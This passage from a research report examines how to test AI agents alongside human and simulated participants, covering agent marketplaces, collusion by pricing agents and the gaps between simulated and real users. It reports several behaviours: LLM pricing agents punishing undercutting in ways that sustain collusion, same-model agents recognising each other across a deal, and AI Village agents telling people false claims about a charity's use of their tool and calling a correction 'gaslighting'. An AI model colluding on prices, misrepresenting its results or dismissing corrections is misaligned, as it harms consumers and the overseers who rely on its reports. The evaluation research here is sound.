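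The price differences are large for a market with a median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates compare the same items across markets, but the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic therefore warns that the estimates may overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

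Participants hardly noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and saw both sets of results without knowing which model had produced each. Seventeen preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

Anthropic suggests that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate preference. Each person's loss was also small. Participants in the real market averaged about five deals each, as buyer or seller, so a difference of about $2.50 per deal would add up to around $13.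 Someone who cared more about getting the right book than about a few dollars could reasonably have preferred the Haiku results.

Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices, after accounting for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. But the agents bargained only with other agents, and a person might walk away from a pushy seller or refuse to deal with that colleague again.

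*Project Deal* therefore tests delegation rather than how people behave in a market with agents. The participants chose the goals and had to accept the results, but only agents took part in the bargaining, so nobody could react to a bad deal. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had, a mistake he would probably have caught if the agent had asked him to confirm. Participants in Normann and colleagues' experiment also delegated, but they could learn from what happened and take back control in the next supergame.

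The market did not test collusion among sellers either, since most of them offered different second-hand items. It does raise the question of whether buyers' and sellers' agents might collude, because models from the same company represented both sides. One participant had told her agent that it could buy itself a gift. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned that it was Claude, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". This was one deal with harmless instructions, but it shows that agents can recognise each other and comment on it. To check whether they also give each other better prices, a tester could hide which agents share a model in some of the markets.

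Anthropic could turn *Project Deal* into a mixed test by randomly choosing half of the participants to bargain for themselves in the same channel. Comparing their deals with the others' would show whether agents get better prices from people than people get from each other, and whether people notice when they do badly against an agent.

### What carries over from simpler algorithms

Whether the market experiments with simple algorithms are a guide to language models depends on how similar the agents' behaviour is. Punishment seems to carry over, though in a gentler form. Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price depended on the previous round:

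price = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

Fish and colleagues found that sellers gradually followed a rival's price changes, both up and down. This is evidence of reward and punishment, although prices can also move together for other reasons. To test whether concern about price wars affected the agents' prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier round and rewrote an agent's notes to express that concern. The agent then charged more.

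Werner's agent stays at the lowest price when one person tries to end a price war by charging more. A language-model agent with a positive δ would raise its own price a little, which makes it more like Normann and Sternberg's tit-for-tat agent, which raised prices in markets with people. Most of the pricing rules that language models wrote in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment also resembled tit-for-tat. So Werner's finding that one agent does not raise prices may not hold for language models. This is only a prediction, but it's easy to test by putting both kinds of agent into the same market with people.

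It is less clear whether unfamiliar partners disrupt language-model agents as much as they disrupt Q-learning agents. Language-model agents don't need millions of rounds of training with a particular rival. Keppo and colleagues' patient pairs met the stopping rule after 195 rounds on average, and the rule required 100 stable rounds, so they must have settled after about 95.

Prices fell when these agents met a Q-learning agent, and in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, adding a seller that priced at random also lowered them. But neither rival is much like a person. Keppo and colleagues say prices fell with the Q-learning agent because it can't interpret the other agent's attempts to cooperate. People can often interpret such attempts, so they may be easier to collude with. They may also undercut more than a Q-learning agent would, and only a test with people can show which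 effect is larger.

Language models also bring the risk of monoculture mentioned earlier. In Anthropic's August tests, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work the same name, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. People would bring more variety to such a group, but that does not help if the group ignores it. Anthropic also tested groups of four agents that had to share facts to find the best option, a task similar to the Hidden Profile game in Yao and colleagues' trial. Groups using Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time and those using other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The poor results of Yao and colleagues' mixed teams may therefore be due more to the agents than to difficulty in working with people.

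Open conversation is the biggest difference from the earlier market experiments. Werner's agent could signal cooperation only through its prices, but a language-model agent can propose a minimum price, explain why it benefits both sides and answer objections. Collusion would then be explicit, and people could react in ways that a game of prices doesn't allow. They might accept the offer, agree and then undercut, refuse because price-fixing is illegal, or report it.

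Agents can also mislead people without planning to. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes the AI Village, a long-running public project in which agents work on shared goals and sometimes deal with people. The agents pitched a tool for checking eligibility for benefits to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined. The agents treated this reply as proof that the tool was useful, and later told other people that Heifer's teams were using it to check over 100 million potential beneficiaries. The agents also spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, and when people told them so, they interpreted the correction as "gaslighting". These incidents suggest that testers can't assume agents will accept a correction just because it comes from a person. They don't show how common such behaviour is, because Kozobarich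 was an outside observer and the AI Village is not a controlled experiment.

A tester could separate the effect of conversation from that of pricing by pairing human sellers with a language-model seller and letting only half of the pairs chat. The difference in prices between the two groups would show how conversation affects collusion. In the pairs that chat, the tester should also record who first suggests a minimum price, whether the other seller agrees and what both then charge.

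## Whether simulated people can replace participants

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 1,800 participants for a single cell of the composition grid, by the earlier formula. A human stand-in, a model that imitates a person and takes a human seat, needs no recruitment or pay. A tester can run it thousands of times and pair exactly the same stand-in with two versions of an agent, whereas a person who has played with one version has already learned something before playing with the other.

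Testing with simulated people is also fast. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* that companies may change an AI assistant every week, while a study with users takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyse.

Testers build simulated participants in two main ways. They can fit a model to records of what people did, as Carroll and colleagues did for the game Overcooked, or they can give a general language model a role, such as a customer who wants to return a lamp. A role takes minutes to write and works even in a game nobody has played yet. A fitted model needs records of people playing, and it has little basis for predicting behavior in situations the records don't contain.

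Sun and colleagues tried the second approach with 40 people who had shopped with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They gave a language model each person's profile and had it repeat the tasks. The model usually matched the person on whether to buy something (an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect), but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. The F1 score may be less impressive than it looks, because if most people bought something, a model that always bought would also score well.

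### An easier customer

The largest comparison uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave this role to 451 people and to 31 language models, and kept the 165 tasks and the agent (GPT-5.2) the same. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also compare one group of people with another.

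The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one. A developer who used that model would have seen a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, missing about four in ten failures. This is the most extreme of 31 results, so the typical overestimate is smaller. The agent did worse with the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues think these models struggled to follow the task instructions, which would make them unrealistic customers.

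Most simulated customers were easier to serve because they were more cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed a name and postcode with no explanation, answered "I am not sure" when asked about the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote in full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight booking. The person kept saying it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip.

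If an agent handles incomplete or irritable messages badly, testers won't see it fail unless some simulated customers send such messages. More runs don't help when the simulated customers are all alike. If every customer volunteers the details the agent needs, testers can't learn what happens when those details are missing, however many conversations they run.

Asking simulated customers to behave more realistically did not fix the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, which played the customer, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. They also grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. This average,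 called the calibration error, grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

A simulated person can also predict results well without talking like a real one, so testers need to check behaviour and outcomes separately. GPT-4o wrote long, polite messages, but it predicted the agent's success almost as well as another group of people did. Its calibration error over all the tasks was 9.6 points, and the groups of people differed from each other by 8.1.

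Two details of the study affect how to interpret its success rates. The benchmark counts a conversation as successful if the final database is correct, but people considered 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. Zhou and colleagues also used an automated judge to exclude conversations in which the participant didn't play the customer properly. Some real customers are careless, so the agent might do worse in deployment than it did in the study.

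### Fixing the wrong fault

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked in *Lost in Simulation* whether simulated customers represent some groups of people better than others. They chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, and used GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. Participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups, and each completed four tasks.

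The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the study can't separate dialect from race. The error columns in the table give the share of conversations in which the agent took the right action with wrong details, left out a necessary action, took an unnecessary one or gave wrong or incomplete information.

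| Customers | Success | Calibration error (points) | Wrong details | Missing action | Extra action | Wrong information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50.0% | – | 32.2% | 17.8% | 5.6% | 31.4% |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 | 25.2% | 18.5% | 9.5% | 16.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 | 39.0% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 | 33.3% | 18.2% | 7.9% | 20.4% |
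| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 | 38.5% | 17.2% | 7.8% | 23.6% |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 | 33.8% | 22.3% | 10.8% | 21.7% |

The difference between the two American groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001). It was largest among people aged 55 and over. In that age group, the agent succeeded in 52.1% of conversations with speakers of the standard dialect and 33.4% of conversations with the other group. The two groups wrote messages of about the same length and were equally polite, so length and politeness don't explain the difference. The differences between countries were not significant.

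For speakers of Standard American English, the average success rate was almost exactly the same as with simulated customers, but only because overestimates on some tasks cancelled underestimates on others. The calibration error was still 11.7 points. Among all American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, but in only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

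Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues measured difficulty with only five simulated runs per task, and an agent that solves a task 31% of the time has about a 16% chance of failing five times in a row. Chance is a weaker explanation for the result on the easier tasks, because the agent's success there fell well below the average for the whole benchmark.

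The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The second column covers the human participants as a whole. Seshadri and colleagues don't break it down by dialect or country, so it doesn't show whether the agent was to blame more often with some groups than with others.

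These figures could lead a developer to fix the wrong fault. Correcting every failure for which only the agent was responsible would remove about 49 of every 100 failures in the simulation, but only about 24 with people. Most of the remaining failures with people would involve an ambiguous request, a misunderstanding or a customer who followed only part of the instructions. To prevent those, the developer would have to make the agent ask better questions or confirm what the customer wants before changing an order.

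When people replace simulated customers, the evidence that customers contribute to more of the failures is stronger than the evidence that agents contribute to fewer. If failures with shared responsibility count towards both sides, the customer's share is 42% with simulated customers and 73% with people, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent's share is 51% with simulated customers and 36% with people, a difference that could be due to chance.

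The choice of language model for the simulated customer also affects the result. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched to the newer simulator between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

### From one customer to a group

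Both studies pair one agent with one user, so applying their results to groups is an inference. Simulated sellers may forgive undercutting the way simulated customers forgive an agent's mistakes, which would make collusion look easier than it is. But language models may behave differently as sellers than as customers. Evidence about groups has to come from games in which several players affect each other.

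*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. For each neighbour, a player earned 7 if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise. Each round, players chose one action for all their neighbours. In one network, each player had 4 neighbours, and in the other they had between 2 and 16. In some versions of the experiment, the neighbours changed every round.

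The researchers tried nine open models on the regular network and chose a version of Llama 4, whose overall cooperation was closest to people's. As with people, its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, and the type of network made little difference when neighbours stayed the same. The next table compares the average cooperation rates and the standard deviation of individual players' rates in percentage points.

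| Network | People, average | Model, average | People, variation | Model, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours, fixed | 37% | 29% | 17 | 7 |
| 2 to 16 neighbours, fixed | 41% | 31% | 16 | 15 |
| Four neighbours, changing | 29% | 24% | 21 | 5 |
| 2 to 16 neighbours, changing | 32% | 36% | 21 | 9 |

The averages are only roughly similar, and the individual players are less similar. People ranged from frequent cooperators to near-constant defectors, while the model's players were much more alike in three of the four networks. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated players who cooperated at random at the average human rate. In at least two networks, these random players reproduced the variation between people better than the language model did.

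The model also reacted differently from people to its neighbours' choices. The researchers calculated how likely players were to cooperate given how many neighbours had just cooperated. In the regular network with fixed neighbours, the model's probabilities after it had cooperated typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. After it had defected, its probability of cooperating changed in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbours cooperated. Replacing a fifth of the players with random ones reduced both errors, but large differences remained.

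### Players that don't change over the rounds

In repeated games, people also change what they do over time. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a single-author working draft, tested this with a public goods game in which groups of four played ten rounds. People's contributions, out of 20 tokens, fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo ran 360 combinations of model and settings, all using Qwen 2.5 models, and on average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The steepest fall in any combination was 0.63 tokens a round.

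Teo attributes this to a fixed depth of reasoning, which a guessing game illustrates. Everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 names 33. One who expects the others to do that names 22, and so on down towards 0. People's guesses spread over several of these steps and average about 37. Each Qwen model mostly gave one or two numbers, and the largest almost always gave 44.4. Teo argues that a model settles on a depth associated with the type of game and keeps it instead of learning from the rounds.

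The public goods results don't prove this, because the groups also differed from human groups in being made up of identical models. When Teo told the largest model what the others had contributed on average, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, about the same as people who cooperate if others do. In human groups, such people lower their contributions when someone else gives little. The model groups may have had no low contributor to start such a decline. Putting one of these models into a group with three people would show whether it lowers its contributions when theirs fall.

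The largest model also kept contributing in the last round even when it had information that the game was about to end, whereas people usually give less. This may be a weakness of older models, since Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models defected in the last round. But a simulated participant that always defects at the end would also differ from people, who only partly reduce their contributions.

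Mixing different models and settings brought the spread of choices closer to people's. People scored 0.200 on a measure of this spread, compared with 0.179 for a mixed population and 0.109 for a single combination of model and settings. Testers who use simulated participants should therefore use several models, although a simulated population can match people's overall variety without including the same types of player.

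### Why a matching average is not enough

A tester usually wants a stand-in in order to learn how people would react to an agent they have never met. An average from earlier games says little about this. Suppose that people cooperate 60% of the time after their partner cooperates and 20% of the time after it defects, while a stand-in cooperates 40% of the time whatever its partner does:

| Partner | People cooperate | Stand-in cooperates |
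|---|---|---|
| Earlier partners, who cooperated half of the time | 40% | 40% |
| New agent that always cooperates | 60% | 40% |
| New agent that always defects | 20% | 40% |

The simulated participant matches people perfectly in the earlier games, but it would make the cooperative agent look worse than it is and the selfish agent look better than it is.

Werner's two-seller market shows that variety in people's strategies also matters. The mix of strategies he estimated for the last supergame implies that people charged about 3.1 on average against his agent. A stand-in that charged 3 in every round would nearly match this average, but the agent would respond by charging 1 and never return to 4, because the stand-in would never charge 1. The simulation would end in a permanent price war, although most people kept the price at 4.

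Errors can cancel out in the average even when each simulated participant imitates a particular person. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people for their opinions on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. Six language models then predicted each person's final opinion from their profile, first opinion and the same comments. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average error, 0.01 points on a five-point scale, because its overestimates and underestimates almost balanced. But its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points, larger than that of four of the other models.

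People also kept their opinions more often than the models did, but moved further when they changed them. The models failed when they had to generate the initial opinions themselves, and detailed profiles did not reliably help. Pohl and colleagues warn that the same problem could arise in a longer simulation, since each round starts from opinions the model has already distorted. A mixed test with many rounds could drift in the same way if simulated people replaced the human participants.

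How a tester describes the participant to the model can greatly affect the results, but no description works best in every case. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 published experiments with 10 models and four ways of describing the participant. They estimated the probability that the simulated and human results would support the same conclusion about an effect. In the strategic games, this probability ranged from 0.19 to 0.65. For GPT-5 nano, it rose from 0.39 to 0.65 when the model received demographic details instead of a general instruction to act as a human participant. For Gemini 3 Flash, it fell from 0.51 with no description to 0.20 with a detailed backstory.

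### A study of teamwork without people

Some findings about human-AI teams come entirely from simulated people. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studied teams of different sizes in which AI agents and simulated human collaborators worked in a shared workspace to find a scientific hypothesis supported by data. Each simulated collaborator had different private guidance.

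*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* reports that, across 1,482 sessions, adding a collaborator with relevant knowledge sometimes made the team do worse because the members failed to coordinate their work. Combining a shared memory with approval gates, which required a particular simulated person's consent for certain actions, improved average performance, most clearly in teams of three.

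It is plausible that larger teams of people would have similar problems, but running more sessions doesn't make this more certain. It makes the result for simulated collaborators more precise without reducing any difference between them and people. The effect of the approval gates is especially uncertain. A language model reads every request and answers quickly, whereas a busy person may approve without reading or keep the team waiting, so the gates could work less well with people. But if the simulated approvers were as agreeable as the simulated customers in τ-bench, they may have let through mistakes that a person would have stopped.

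The researchers could check this with their existing software, because their environment comes from *Collaborative Gym* (2024), which also has a version for human participants. That project recruited people to plan trips, analyse data and write literature surveys with an agent based on GPT-4o. The researchers could run some of the two- and three-person teams with real collaborators to see whether an extra member still lowers performance and whether the gates still help.

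### How to validate a stand-in

Simulated people are most useful where tests with human participants are weakest. Testers can run them through thousands of situations in search of a rare failure, and can use them to test an agent that might do real harm to human participants. They are also good for comparing early versions of an agent, most of which will never reach users. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain. The tester should report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as in simulation.

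For multi-agent tests, the check should also cover unfamiliar partners. A tester could do this in five steps:

1. Record people playing with several agents that behave differently, such as one that forgives quickly and one that punishes for a long time.
2. Build the stand-in with the data from all but one of these agents. Leaving out a random sample of rounds is not enough, because the remaining rounds would reveal how people react to every agent.
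3. Use the stand-in to predict how people will play with the missing agent, and register the prediction. It should include the average result, the variation between groups and the reactions to important moves, such as undercutting.
4. Compare the prediction with the play of people whose data did not help to build the stand-in. The difference between two groups of people shows how accurate a prediction can be. Players who act at random at people's average rate set the minimum, because a stand-in that predicts no better than they do is useless.
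5. Repeat the process with each agent left out in turn, and use the stand-in only for the kinds of agent and the measures that it predicted well.

Werner's data would allow a small version of this test, because some participants faced two of his simple agents and others faced two with more complicated punishments. A stand-in built from the first group's data should predict the lower prices in the second group. If it predicts higher prices, it doesn't capture how people react to an agent they can't understand.

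The check needs fewer people than a full test, but more than a handful. If half of the groups cooperate with the new agent, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 96 independent groups. Werner's markets with one person and one agent had 32 independent observations. With that many groups, the margin is about 17 points, so a fairly poor simulation of people could pass.

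A simulated person that predicts typical behaviour well may still get rare failures wrong. If one simulated run in a thousand fails, the tester has found a situation worth repeating with participants, but doesn't yet know how often people would get into it.

A validation can also become outdated, because a new version of the underlying language model may behave differently, as the two versions of Claude Sonnet did in the shopping tasks. An agent trained with the stand-in can learn to exploit reactions that people don't have. Its score with the stand-in then rises without any benefit to users, so the tester needs to repeat the validation with new participants after training.

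## When the participants do not play like the people in deployment

Participants in a test can behave differently from the people the agent will meet in deployment, even though testing with real people avoids the errors of a bad imitation. They may be students instead of hotel managers, or beginners instead of experts. They usually play for less than an hour and for a few euros, and some don't take the test seriously. Each of these differences can make a coordination failure or collusion look more or less likely than it is.

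### Students, online workers and the general public

Snowberg and Yariv (2018), in *Testing the Waters*, gave the same paid survey to three groups: almost all of the undergraduates at Caltech, a very selective US university; workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk; and a sample of US adults that matched the population in age, income and gender. The survey included two prisoner's dilemmas, each played once with a random partner.

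| | Students | Online workers | US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 819 | 995 | 1,001 |
| Average pay | $29.08 | $10.50 | $10.26 |
| Selfish choice in the prisoner's dilemma | 68% | 57% | 46% |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 14 | 26 | 39 |
| Correct answers to three trick questions | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

These differences matter more in groups. If a task needs all three members of a group to cooperate, and they choose independently, it would succeed in 3% of groups of students, 8% of groups of online workers and 16% of groups of US adults. Individually, the US adults cooperated 1.7 times as often as the students, but their groups would succeed almost five times as often.

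The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a token was worth three times as much to the students and many of them had taken earlier versions of the survey. When students first took it in 2013, they gave away about as much as the online workers did later, so part of the difference in generosity comes from practice. But pay can't explain the whole pattern, because the online workers and the US adults earned the same per token but differed by 11 points in the prisoner's dilemma.

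Some of the public's cooperation may also be confusion. The US adults cooperated 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choices. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, describes an experiment by Recalde and colleagues in which students contributed more to a public good than was most profitable when that amount was low, but less when it was high, which kindness would not explain. Confusion looks like cooperation in a one-round dilemma, but in a repeated market a seller who picks prices at random would break up collusion.

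Relationships between behaviours were more stable across groups than average behaviour was. Snowberg and Yariv compared 55 correlations, such as the one between risk-taking and generosity, and found that two groups showed significant effects in opposite directions in only 7% of them. They also suggest that students fall at one end of the range for most behaviours, so results with students can serve as a bound for the wider population. They kept this conclusion in the journal version (Snowberg and Yariv, 2021).

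### What professionals bring with them

A pricing agent will mostly interact with people who set prices for a living. Fréchette reviewed 13 papers that compared students with people who had relevant work experience. In nine of the 13, the two groups responded to the game similarly. Where they differed, the professionals' play was usually further from the theoretical prediction.

In games about cooperation, the theory usually predicts selfish play, so people who depart further from it can be more cooperative. Compared with students, coffee-mill executives in Costa Rica sent a partner more money, and Japanese shrimp fishermen contributed more to a public good. In another game, a public good was provided only if total contributions reached a set level. Nurses started far above that level and finished close to it, while students started close to it and then fell well below.

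Beyer, Tebbe and colleagues (2019), in *Subject pool effects in price competition games*, tested collusion in two-seller markets, first with students and then with professionals. They ran the markets both with and without communication. The professionals colluded more, but allowing communication had a similar effect in both groups. A test with students may therefore underestimate how high prices will go but still correctly show which of two designs raises them more.

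Professionals may also coordinate sooner. In an experiment that Fréchette describes, each employee in a group chose how hard to work, and everyone's profit depended on the lowest effort. Managers could offer bonuses for more effort. Groups managed by executive MBA students reached a good outcome faster than groups managed by undergraduates, although both eventually did about equally well. A short test with undergraduate managers would therefore have exaggerated the coordination failure.

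Work experience can also mislead people. In 1985, Burns had nine wool buyers and nine economics students bid in 15 auctions for identical goods. Prices dropped sharply during each session, but seven of the nine wool buyers said they hadn't noticed. In real wool auctions, prices vary within a day because the quality of the wool varies, so the buyers had learned to ignore such changes. The students earned much more. Incentives may explain part of the difference, since the students had to write a graded essay about the experiment, while the buyers competed only to be named the best trader.

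A professional in a mixed test might misread an agent in the same way. A shop manager who is used to rivals clearing out old stock could mistake the agent's punishment for undercutting for a sale. This may make collusion harder in the test, but the same mistake could occur in deployment. The mistake distorts the result only if the manager would have clues in the real market that the test leaves out.

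### A result that changed between countries

Comparisons between two versions of a test seem to carry over from one group of people to another better than averages do. But the evidence for this comes mostly from games between people, and one comparison between human and AI partners carried over less well.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports how 600 people in Japan played two of Karpus and colleagues' games and compares their choices with those of the 604 people who had played in the United States. The table shows how often participants cooperated. For the trust game, it covers only second players whose partner had already trusted them.

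| | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

In the trust game, the gap between human and AI partners was 41 points in the United States and 10 in Japan, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). Japanese participants who exploited an AI also reported more guilt than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

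The researchers conclude that people in Japan don't exploit cooperative machines more than cooperative humans, but the data support a weaker claim, that they do so less than Americans. The 10-point gap in Japan between cooperation with humans and with AI was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds of cooperating with an AI runs from a third of the odds with a human to slightly above them. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), people cooperated less with machines, and changing the ethnicity of the machine's virtual face reduced this bias in both Japan and the United States. That would be surprising if Japanese participants had no such bias.

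A company that tested an agent only in the United States might therefore expect people in Japan to exploit the agent more than they actually would. The company would then underestimate the agent's profits if it sells goods, and the stability of its collusion if it has learned to collude.

Cooperation between people also varies between countries. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries, in which about two thirds cooperated. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) used nationally representative samples from 125 countries and found that cooperation was more common in countries with higher incomes and longer life expectancy. However, an earlier survey of 1,506 studies, cited by the researchers who ran the Japanese games, found little variation between 70 societies. The newer evidence is probably better for comparing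 countries because people in every country played the same game, but it doesn't show how they would treat a machine.

Even within one country, a test can leave out many of the people an agent will meet. Of the 1,163 people who logged in to the Japanese experiment, 19% failed the questions about the rules, and another 30% gave up or never got a partner. Those questions keep careless participants out of the data, but a deployed agent will also deal with people who misunderstand the rules. Everyone in *Project Deal* worked for the company that ran it. Customer-service agents made more errors with some groups of users than with others.

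### Stakes, length and playing around

Low pay seems to slow people's learning more than it changes how they eventually play, at least in one experiment that Fréchette describes. Cooper and colleagues had Chinese students and textile managers play a game in which factories could hide their true productivity from a central planner, who would otherwise raise their targets. Some students could expect about 30 yuan per game and others five times as much. At the time, an associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month. The better-paid students playing as factories thought ahead more at first, but the difference had disappeared after 36 games.

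Higher pay can't reproduce everything people have at stake in deployment. Werner's participants earned roughly 40 cents a round, and a computer played all 60 buyers, so high prices hurt nobody. Real managers have customers who complain and competition authorities that can fine their firm, which may make them more cautious about colluding, but they also have far more to gain from it. In a cooperative task, participants lose a few points when two simulated cars crash, so they may take risks that real drivers wouldn't. Real drivers can also be too cautious, and two drivers will block the road if each waits for the other.

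The right length of a test depends on how often the same parties will meet in deployment. Two drivers may meet only once at a junction, while two hotels may compete for decades. Human prices rise with experience, which suggests that a short test usually makes people look worse at cooperating. But Normann and colleagues found that delegating to an algorithm raised prices only at first, so a test with a single supergame would have exaggerated the danger.

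Longer play can also reduce differences between groups. In a public goods game by Belot and colleagues, which Fréchette discusses, non-students contributed more than students, but the difference was no longer significant by round 10. But when bank employees and students priced financial options in another experiment, the students moved closer to the theoretical price with practice and the bank employees moved further away.

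Some people play around because the test is a game, as many of Carroll and colleagues' participants did in Overcooked. This lowers team scores and makes coordination failures look more common. In a market test, one seller who undercuts just to see what happens can start a price war. Excluding these participants isn't always right, because new users of a real agent are curious too. The tester should write the exclusion rule before the sessions and report the results with and without the excluded participants.

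### Participants who ask a chatbot

People who take part online can paste the rules of a game into a chatbot and copy its answer. The AI then makes some of the human player's decisions, and a mixed test becomes more like an agents-only run. Werner and the researchers who studied Japan ran their sessions in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A repeat of either experiment today might therefore measure a different kind of participant, even if it recruited from the same website.

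A small share of such participants can affect many groups. Suppose that one person in five uses a chatbot. Then 36% of markets with two people contain at least one of them, as do 49% of markets with three people and 74% of matching groups of six:

share of groups affected = 1 − (1 − share of people)^(group size)

Chatbot advice may or may not raise prices. A chatbot that finds the most profitable reply to Werner's single agent would tell people to keep charging 4, which would raise prices. But in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment, neutral advice from a language model had no significant effect on prices. Many participants would also receive similar advice, so they would vary less than real sellers do.

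In a pricing game, a tester can't detect chatbot use from writing style, because participants only type numbers. Short time limits make it harder to consult a chatbot, but they also make the game harder for participants who don't use one. A laboratory with locked computers is a better solution, though it limits who can take part. Charness, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe a marked shift from laboratory to online experiments and suspect that the laboratory might have been the better choice for many of the questions studied. The risk of chatbot use is another reason to choose a laboratory.

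If the people in deployment will use chatbots too, the tester shouldn't try to keep chatbots out of the test. A better design gives a randomly chosen half of the groups an assistant whose use the software records, so that the tester can measure what difference the assistant makes.

### Why reweighting individuals fails in groups

Pollsters often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. This doesn't always work, even for individuals. When Snowberg and Yariv reweighted the students to match the public's gender and racial make-up, the differences in behaviour remained. Reweighting has a further problem with groups, as a simple example shows.

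Suppose three people sell in a market, and high prices last only if none of them undercuts the others. If 30% of people in the test are undercutters, high prices last in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34% of groups. If only 10% of people in deployment are undercutters, high prices would last in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of groups.

A tester who reweights individuals would get 44% instead of 73%. In the test, a person who doesn't undercut ends up in a market with high prices 49% of the time, because both of the others must also refrain. An undercutter never ends up in such a market. Counting the two kinds of people as 90% and 10% of the sample therefore gives 0.9 × 49% = 44%. The weights change how much each person counts, but these people still played with partners from a population with 30% undercutters.

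Reweighting whole groups gives the right answer in this example. The table shows how common each kind of group is.

| Undercutters in the group | Test (30% undercutters) | Deployment (10% undercutters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3% | 72.9% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 24.3% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.1% |

Each group with no undercutters would count 72.9 / 34.3 = 2.1 times. The correction is much less reliable in the other direction. If 10% of test participants and 30% of people in deployment were undercutters, each group with two undercutters would count seven times, and a test with 100 groups would contain only about three such groups.

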